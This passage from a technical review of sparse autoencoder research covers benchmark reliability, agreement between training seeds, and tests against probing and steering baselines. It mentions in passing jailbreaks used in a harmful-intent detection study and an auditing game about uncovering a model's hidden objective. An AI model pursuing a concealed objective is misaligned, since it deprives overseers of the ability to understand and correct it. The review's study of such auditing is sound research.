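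Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tests whether removing a latent has the same effect as removing its counterpart in an SAE from another training run. The SAEs are for the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. If δ is the change in the model's output from removing the first latent, and δ′ the change from removing its counterpart, the pair passes when

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

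where both sums run over a set of images. Between trained SAEs, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. When the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, none did.

That zero is almost inevitable given the geometry. At the layer where the removal happens, the smallest possible error between two latents whose directions have cosine c is 1 − c², so an error of 0.25 requires a cosine of at least 0.87. Random directions in these models have cosines far below that. The capped decoder would probably fail too, since it can reach only about 0.6. Li's test is therefore sensitive to the accuracy of decoder directions, which these baselines lack. However, a pass shows only that two training runs agree, and they could agree on the same mixture of features.

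### Earth embeddings

In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained L1, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on vectors from two public satellite datasets, AlphaEarth and Tessera. Each vector has 64 or 128 numbers and is a model's summary of a year of satellite observations of one 10-metre pixel. As a baseline, they also trained a BatchTopK SAE with its decoder frozen at random values.

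One test compares each latent with published maps, whose classes were sorted into 20 groups such as water and cropland. On AlphaEarth, 88% of the latents matched at most one group, and most matched none, while a typical entry of the original vector matched 12. Another test measures how quickly a latent's activation changes across the landscape. BatchTopK and Matryoshka latents had 23% to 32% of their variance within patches 640 metres wide, compared with 9% for entries of the original vector.

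The SAE with a random decoder had both properties, so neither depended on learned directions. Accurate reconstruction did depend on them, since the trained SAEs left one-eighth as much variance unexplained as the baseline on AlphaEarth.

Benson and colleagues conclude that narrow matches and fine spatial detail follow from sparsity. For the matches, this is close to a consequence of the scoring rule. A latent counts as matching a class if its activation separates pixels inside the class from those outside with an AUROC of at least 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. For a latent that is either on or off,

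AUROC = 0.5 + (share of class pixels where it fires − share of other pixels where it fires) / 2

so the two shares must differ by at least 30 percentage points. With 16 of 1,024 latents active on each pixel, the average latent fires on only 1.6% of pixels and can't match a broad class like cropland, whatever it has learned. The baseline's encoder did train, however, so the comparison can't show whether sparsity alone also produces the finer spatial detail.

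## Audits of the benchmarks

Most of the evidence that one SAE variant has better latents than another on language models comes from SAEBench, so it depends on how reliable SAEBench's metrics are. David Chanin tested those metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). He measured how much the scores vary when the SAE stays the same, whether they rise during training, whether they separate one variant from another, and how well they agree with planted features in synthetic data.

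Chanin co-wrote both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, so he had little reason to exaggerate SAEBench's faults. But he used his own synthetic data as the ground truth.

The audit covers sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). It also covers sae-probes, a version of sparse probing added to SAEBench after publication. Sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of five, and cross-validation to set each classifier's regularisation strength.

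### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin ran every metric five times, with different random seeds, on the same public Gemma Scope SAE (JumpReLU, about 65,000 latents, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B). Any spread in the scores is therefore noise from the scoring.

Suppose two SAEs are equally good and a researcher scores each of them once. If a single score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With s known exactly, 95% of such differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × s. Since s is only an estimate from five runs, the multiplier comes from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and rises to 2.776:

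smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For single-latent probing s is 0.009, so a difference below 0.035 could easily be noise. The table applies the formula to the main metrics.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
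| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 20 latents removed | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 20 latents removed | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
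| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With 10 or 20 latents removed, TPP's threshold is larger than its average score, so a single comparison at either setting is almost worthless. Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting for both SCR and TPP, while the SAEBench paper's main results use 20.

RAVEL's combined score has a standard deviation of only 0.001, but the two components it averages, cause and isolation, have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If their errors were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The errors must almost cancel, perhaps because the algorithm selects more latents in some runs, which raises the cause score and lowers isolation by a similar amount.

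The thresholds are rough because five runs are too few to estimate s precisely. The true standard deviation could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The standard deviation also differs between SAEs, and for single-latent probing it was only 0.003 to 0.006 on three other public SAEs. Averaging three runs per SAE lowers the threshold from Chanin's formula to about 2.3s, or 0.020 for single-latent probing.

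### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with k at 50 and 100, for 1.5 billion tokens each. He ran every metric on 28 checkpoints per SAE. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score improved with training. TPP improved with up to 10 latents removed, but got worse for all four SAEs with 50 or more removed. SCR got worse for both BatchTopK SAEs even with 10 latents removed, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

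He concludes that SCR and TPP respond to something other than quality, since their scores would otherwise imply that training makes an SAE worse. This assumes that training improves an SAE in every respect, which isn't certain. Karvonen and colleagues had found that absorption increases with training. If narrower latents fire in place of a gender latent on some inputs, removing gender really does become harder.

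Some results on Qwen3-8B fit this explanation. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of text and scored them with SAEBench. The table shows results for their SAEs with about 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 80.

| Design | SCR, 5 million tokens | SCR, 500 million tokens | Absorption, 5 million tokens | Absorption, 500 million tokens |
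|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.282 | 0.180 | 0.026 | 0.120 |
| JumpReLU | 0.336 | 0.206 | 0.010 | 0.167 |
| Matryoshka | 0.290 | 0.372 | 0.018 | 0.026 |

SCR fell in the two designs where absorption rose, and improved in the one where absorption stayed low. This is weak evidence because each entry has only one SAE, but it suggests that a falling SCR score may sometimes reflect a real fault in the SAE. Absorption is a less convincing explanation for Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs, whose SCR and TPP scores also fell when the tests removed 50 or more latents.

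### Separating one variant from another

A metric is useful for ranking variants only if their scores differ by more than the metric's own fluctuations. Chanin divided the spread between his four SAEs' average scores by the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14 for explained variance, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 4.2 for single-latent probing, 2.6 for RAVEL's combined score and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Explained variance is therefore by far the most precise of these metrics, but it can still rank designs wrongly, as it did on SynthSAEBench.

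Researchers often compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four, so Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in the number of nested dictionaries drawn at each training step, from one to four. He trained each variant from three random seeds and split the variation in every score into the parts due to the variant, the training seed and the checkpoint. In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. He therefore took a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence of a difference, and only seven of the 34 scores exceeded that threshold.

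| Score | Share due to variant | Share due to training seed | Share due to checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of latents alive | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Explained variance | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Sae-probes, one latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

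The other three metrics that passed were squared error, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, and sae-probes with five latents. RAVEL's pass is not very reliable, because the training seed affected its scores as much as the variant did. Its rankings of the four variants had an average correlation of only 0.20 between seeds.

For single-latent probing, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variation and the variant for 5%. A researcher who trained each variant once would mostly be comparing seeds. The noise thresholds don't account for variation between seeds, because they come from rescoring an already trained SAE.

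For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR with 10 latents removed, the best variant was different with each seed. This proves little, as Chanin acknowledges. If every winner were random, about 13 of the scores would have a different winner with each seed.

It is also possible that the four variants have equally good latents, in which case a good metric should not separate them. Squared error ranked the variants in the same order with every seed, so Chanin knows they differ in reconstruction, but he has no independent measure of their latents. The comparison with synthetic data provides such a measure.

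### Agreement with planted features

Chanin built versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR for SynthSAEBench and ran them on 35 trained SAEs, covering the benchmark's five designs at seven L0s from 15 to 45. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so he couldn't test them this way.

Some of the probing tasks test for a single planted feature. Others test for a combination, such as two features being present together, because a human concept may correspond to several features. "The letter L", for instance, could be a capital L or a lower-case one.

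The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 when a metric ranks the SAEs in the same order as comparison with the true features does, and −1 when it reverses that order. MCC measures how well decoder directions match the features, and F1 measures how accurately latents detect them. All of these tasks use only the 4,096 most frequent features, to match the number of latents in each SAE.

| Metric and tasks | Setting | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
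|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 1 latent | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

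Sparse probing agrees well with MCC, and Chanin counts agreement with either measure as a success. The evidence is weaker for probes that use one latent, the setting in SAEBench's main results, because those correlations seem to rest on only 15 of the 35 SAEs. With 15 SAEs, a correlation below about 0.52 is not significant at the 5% level.

Probing also distinguishes poorly between good and very good SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE classified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

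Probing also ignores the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE among its latents, sparse probing with five latents scored 0.857 instead of 0.858. Automated interpretability stayed at 0.790. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR from 0.208 to about 0. Probing can agree with MCC, which depends only on decoder directions, because ordinary training improves the encoder and decoder together. The two metrics may disagree on a design that improves only the encoder or only the decoder.

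TPP at its standard setting has no correlation with MCC and a strong negative correlation with F1. As a control, Chanin ran TPP on rarer features that the SAEs have no room to represent, where a good metric should not correlate with quality. TPP correlated more strongly with MCC on these features, at 0.42 with 10 latents removed and 0.75 with 100.

SCR with 10 latents removed ranks the trained SAEs about as well as single-latent probing does, but it underrates a perfect dictionary. Chanin built one from the 4,096 most frequent features, with exactly the right activations, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is probably because a perfect dictionary represents the unwanted feature with a single latent. The test still removes 10, and the other nine may carry information that the classifier needs. Removing 500 would make this worse, which fits the negative correlation at that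 setting.

### Which published rankings survive

Matryoshka led on most of SAEBench's labelled-concept tests, including SCR and TPP, but its leads on those two are now much weaker evidence in its favour. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, Matryoshka's SCR score was 0.082 higher than BatchTopK's, well above the noise threshold of 0.031. But if SCR can rank a perfect dictionary below ordinary ones, even a large lead on it need not mean better latents.

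Claims of smaller differences have less support. C2R, the penalty aimed at absorption, beat the similar OrtSAE by 0.019 on SCR and 0.017 on TPP, but both differences are below the thresholds for removing 10 or 20 latents. Brzozowski and Chung's argument that aligned training improves latents also loses support, because it relied on SCR. So does SAEBench's finding that widening a dictionary lowers SCR and TPP scores in most designs.

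Matryoshka's lead on single-latent probing was already in doubt, and the tables by Ghosh and colleagues show that such a lead can reverse. On Qwen3-8B, with a target L0 of 80 and 500 million training tokens, Matryoshka scored 0.705 and BatchTopK 0.669. The gap of 0.036 just exceeds the threshold of 0.035. With 5 million tokens, BatchTopK scored 0.703 and Matryoshka 0.662, a slightly larger gap in the other direction. The better design may depend on the amount of data, but one SAE per design probably isn't enough to tell, because training seeds caused most of the variation in this score in Chanin's test.

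A lead on RAVEL is easier to distinguish from scoring noise. The noise thresholds for the combined score are about 0.004 and 0.012 on the two Gemma Scope SAEs that Chanin tested. A larger lead could still come from the training seed, and no one has checked the metric against planted features.

Chanin left out absorption because it diagnoses one fault instead of measuring general quality. The audit therefore neither supports nor weakens Matryoshka's lead on absorption, which is its largest. Variation between training runs can't explain that lead, because Jin and colleagues found a gap far larger than their margins over five runs. Ghosh and colleagues also found much less absorption in Matryoshka on Qwen3-8B after 500 million tokens.

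The audit's training tests use only Gemma-2-2B, the four different SAEs have one training seed each, and the similar Matryoshka variants may still have been improving after 300 million tokens. Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC fell from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed the synthetic data, but each figure comes from five SAEs, too few for a reliable correlation. He also cannot establish that a metric that passes his tests is correct on a language model, where the true features are unknown.

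### Agreement between training runs

Another check, which needs no labels or planted features, is whether two SAEs trained in the same way find the same features. If SAEs found the features a model really uses, the two sets should match.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents per SAE, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000.

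Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Widening the dictionary or raising k reduced the overlap between SAEs, while longer training increased it.

Many of the unshared latents had poor descriptions, but some were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer words. An SAE from one training run can therefore lack interpretable latents that appear in an SAE from another run.

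L1 and gated SAEs overlapped more between seeds than TopK SAEs did. In the 2026 version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK's abrupt switching between latents may make training more sensitive to its starting point.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how consistently latents recur across training runs for several sparse autoencoder designs on GPT-2, with about 16,000 latents each. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did.

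| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs can also match on explained variance, a proxy metric, and still have a threefold difference in unstable latents, though at slightly different L0s.

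However, reproducible latents aren't necessarily correct. L1 SAEs are the most stable in the table, but they had the lowest MCC on SynthSAEBench at its standard settings and the most absorption in SAEBench. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so one would expect it to recur across seeds.

In the main TopK experiment, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this by removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but this still did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing the stable ones. The unstable latents are not just noise, however, since they tended to point into the same region of the activation space in every run, even though their individual directions changed.

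Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a synthetic test, where they planted 80 features in general positions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. A latent for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, because the SAEs repeatedly found the plane but divided it differently each time.

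GPT-2 is a much less clear-cut case. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents spread over 59% to 65% as many dimensions as the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Regions that large would overlap considerably by chance. The similarity between seeds was greater than chance would produce, since a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. The researchers say their evidence supports a possible mechanism but doesn't show that it causes every unstable latent.

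Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Measuring stability did reveal one failure that automated interpretability didn't. On a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable across seeds, although many still had high-scoring descriptions.

### More data and the same scores

To find out how much text an SAE needs, Ghosh and colleagues trained four designs on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared the results with a reference SAE of the same kind trained on 500 million tokens. Many SAEBench scores were already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, and several showed no steady trend. The latents showed a different pattern, and the table gives the share on Gemma-2-2B that matched a latent in the reference SAE under the strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used.

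| Design | 5 million tokens | 25 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| L1 | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

These figures measure agreement with a longer-trained SAE, so they aren't directly comparable with agreement between seeds. The SAEs may also have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that the paper prints, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would otherwise be very unlikely. A shared start would make agreement easier, so it would make the low figures for BatchTopK more surprising.

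It is also unclear whether the differences come from the smaller SAEs' less varied data, their shorter training or both. Ghosh and colleagues say that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once. The two statements can't both be true, because at their batch size of 2,048, 5 million tokens provide about 2,400 steps and 500 million provide about 244,000.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that small amounts of data are enough for many purposes, as long as they don't depend on individual latents. But their scores may make the SAEs look more alike than they are. On Qwen3-8B, a BatchTopK SAE with a target L0 of 80 recovered 98.4% of the loss after 5 million tokens and 98.9% after 500 million, so the smaller run left about 45% more of the loss unrecovered (1.6% versus 1.1%). Chanin's results raise the same doubt about the other metrics, since a score that barely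 changes may be too coarse to register what the extra data improved.

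## Performance on practical tasks against simpler methods

A benchmark score matters only if SAEs that score higher are also more useful. Researchers have therefore tested SAEs on tasks that people already do in other ways, such as classifying texts or changing what a model writes. The results bear on three questions that papers often merge: whether SAEs beat simpler methods, whether some SAE variants do better than others, and whether proxy scores predict success. The answers can differ, since every variant could perform worse than a plain linear classifier while some still perform much better than others.

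### Classifying texts under difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. An SAE's latents carry less information than the activation they reconstruct, so a classifier trained on the activation should outperform one trained on the latents, given plenty of clean data. The researchers hoped SAEs would help when data are scarce or faulty, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents might learn fewer accidental patterns.

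The SAE probe is a sparse probe on 16 or 128 latents, read at a text's last token instead of averaged over all tokens. The baselines are logistic regression on the full activation and four other standard classifiers. Most experiments used Gemma-2-9B with public JumpReLU SAEs, and a replication on Llama-3.1-8B used TopK SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated choosing a method before seeing the test data. On each dataset, they picked the method with the highest validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Adding SAE probes can therefore lower the recorded test score. For example, if an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and 0.87 on the test, while logistic regression scores 0.90 and 0.89, including the SAE probe lowers the recorded test score by 0.02.

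With up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also did not meaningfully improve the average score with fewer examples, even as few as two, or when one class made up as little as 5% of the data.

Validation data can't guide the choice of method if their labels are wrong or the test texts are of a different kind. Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression under those conditions. Logistic regression did better on average, both when they flipped some training labels and when they tested on altered texts, such as translations.

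One of the translated datasets asks whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French texts, because it detects the English phrase rather than the concept and doesn't fire on the French phrase at all.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text had a slight advantage on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested this approach on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. Much of the apparent advantage had come from letting only the SAE probe use the whole text.

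### Steering a model towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting concepts in text and for making a model write about them. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, so each one has a latent that is supposed to represent it, which should favour the SAEs.

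One simple baseline, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the resulting direction to its activations as it generates text. SAE steering adds a latent's decoder direction in the same way. The prompting baseline uses an instruction to include the concept, written by another language model.

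A language model then rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, answers the request and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
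|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes small additions to the model's weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

The SAEs' poor detection score is due in large part to the descriptions. Using 144 labelled examples to choose a latent from the same SAE closed about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. But a classifier that only counts words did almost as well as the chosen latents, so these concepts seem fairly easy to detect from vocabulary.

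Choosing latents that detect the concept better did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs. Difference-in-means steered better than the SAEs, but both did far worse than prompting. Prompting's steering score rose from about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on the larger Gemma-2-9B, while the SAEs' score stayed at 0.16 to 0.17.

SAEs have done better in later work on the same benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for latents that fire often on posts with a particular tag, discarded rare tags and latents with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites' topics, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents came close to AxBench's score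 for LoRA, though prompting was still better.

The LoRA score is not directly comparable because it comes from AxBench's concepts and from different layers. Wu and colleagues fixed those concepts in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen chose which concepts to test based on the quality of the match. Prompting also scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's tags than on AxBench's concepts, which suggests that the tags are easier. Their study shows that some latents steer well once they are labelled correctly, but it is weaker evidence that an SAE will have a usable latent for the concept a particular user needs.

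### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had designed the gated and JumpReLU SAEs, published a negative result of its own in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B to recognise prompts asking for help with something harmful. The main test used new datasets and new jailbreaks (additions to a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals). It also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous prompt.

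A linear probe was almost perfect even on these unfamiliar prompts, but the best single latent did worse. Classifiers with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but generalised less well than the linear probe, although the team had predicted they would generalise better. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions did slightly worse than those trained on the original activations, so reconstruction lost some of the information.

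The SAEs did help clean the training data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed such clues before training any final classifier. The linear probe would presumably have learned them otherwise, so the SAE contributed to the probe's score.

Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of their own result, other groups' failures on probing, steering and unlearning, and faults such as absorption. They do not call SAEs useless. They recommend that future work spend much less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on understanding and fixing known faults. They cite Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example.

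In a comment on the post, Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not lead to classifiers that generalise better. On this view, the experiment tests whether depending on only a few concepts helps a classifier, not whether the SAE found the right ones. As with the chess facts, the model may have no single feature for harmful intent that a latent could match. A member of the team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that a gap this large suggests the SAE lacks the right concepts. The result counts against SAEs as a tool for this job, but Marks seems right that it provides little evidence about how well they recover the model's features.

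### Whether the variant matters

Most of these results can't be used to rank variants, because AxBench and the work on harmful intent tested only JumpReLU SAEs. In the post on harmful intent, the DeepMind team also proposed a new JumpReLU penalty that discourages latents from firing on a large share of tokens. They compared it with the ordinary JumpReLU, gated and TopK designs on reconstruction and interpretability scores, but did not try it on harmful intent. Further training on chat conversations raised the best single latent's score at detecting harmful intent.

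Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probing tasks on eight SAE designs, from the original L1 SAE of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024, using SAEs from SAEBench with about 16,000 latents. For each design, they averaged the scores over the datasets and kept the result from the best L0. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant, and the scores varied much more than the trend could explain.

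This doesn't show that the variants are equally good. The comparison tested whether scores rise with publication date, and the variants could differ a lot without producing such a trend. With only eight variants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant at the usual level. Probing may also be too insensitive, since SAEs with frozen random decoders scored close to trained ones on single-latent probing in tests by Korznikov and colleagues. However, Chanin's audit found small but reliable differences between similar Matryoshka variants on a probing benchmark that also has 113 datasets. The choice of variant probably has a small effect on this kind of classification.

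### Whether proxy scores predict usefulness

Newer designs reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity but perform hardly any better on these classification tasks. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about their paper, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

Their own experiments suggest a narrower conclusion, that reconstruction was associated with usefulness when L0 changed but barely when the design changed. For a given width, the public JumpReLU SAEs made better probes when their L0 was higher, and a higher L0 also improves reconstruction. Unfortunately, papers that introduce a new variant use reconstruction to compare designs.

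Interpretability scores predict practical performance a little better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks a pool of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance, and reports a Kendall's tau of about 0.30 between the two rankings. If there are no ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE in a pair is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and sometimes reversed when more latents were active.

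Jørgensen and Hansen found that low L0 made little difference to how well their latents steered. They present this as a contrast with the earlier finding, but the two results are compatible, because SAEs with a high L0 could steer just as well on average even if interpretability scores no longer identify the best ones.

### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

Every task so far starts with a concept that someone has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this explains why SAEs do badly. A linear probe needs labelled examples of the concept, and a prompt needs a description of it. Someone who wants to know which qualities of a headline attract readers has neither, because they don't yet know which concepts matter. An SAE can supply thousands of candidates without being told what to look for. If SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, losing to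 supervised methods on known ones doesn't settle whether they are worth training.

One of their two main examples is a study that Movva also led. Its method trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts such as headlines, selects the latents that best predict an outcome such as reader engagement, and has a language model describe them. These descriptions serve as hypotheses, for instance that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the same steps without an SAE, asking a language model directly, or using topic models or short word sequences. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

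In the other example, Lindsey and colleagues used a method closely related to SAEs to study a language model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. When the model had finished the first line, which ended in "grab it", units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, and the second line ended in "rabbit". Experiments that altered these activations confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

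Peng and colleagues also point out that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. Once a researcher has used an SAE to identify surprise as a possible factor, they can label the headlines for surprise directly and test the idea without the SAE. A latent that misses many surprising headlines would make a poor classifier, but it may still lead to a correct hypothesis.

Simpler methods have matched SAEs on some discovery tasks too. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text disagreed with many of the labels. A majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. But logistic regression also flagged mislabelled sentences. The latent was right more often than logistic regression on those sentences, but the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the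 latent must have done worse on the rest.

In another dataset, a latent for punctuation showed that texts written by ChatGPT were more likely to end in a full stop than texts written by people. The researchers found the same pattern with logistic regression by running it on millions of other tokens and looking at where it responded most. They say the SAE made such discoveries considerably easier in practice. They also suspect that logistic regression would miss a clue that was only the second or third most important, because it produces one overall direction, while an SAE offers many latents to inspect.

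Marks says something similar happened in model auditing. In a game in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. He thinks SAEs are more promising when the concept is known but no data isolate it, such as when removing gender from a biased classifier of professions. Even there, deleting gendered words from the texts worked well. He says this makes him less confident that the SAE method will succeed on harder cases, though he still thinks few other methods could attempt them.

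Peng and colleagues treat all closely related designs as SAEs and expect the best architecture to change, but they don't compare variants on discovery. The choice of variant could matter more for discovery than for classification, because checking a hypothesis afterwards protects against false discoveries but not missed ones. For example, if narrower latents have absorbed the most common kinds of surprise, the general surprise latent may no longer predict clicks well enough to be selected, and a researcher who had never thought of surprise would have no reason to look for it.
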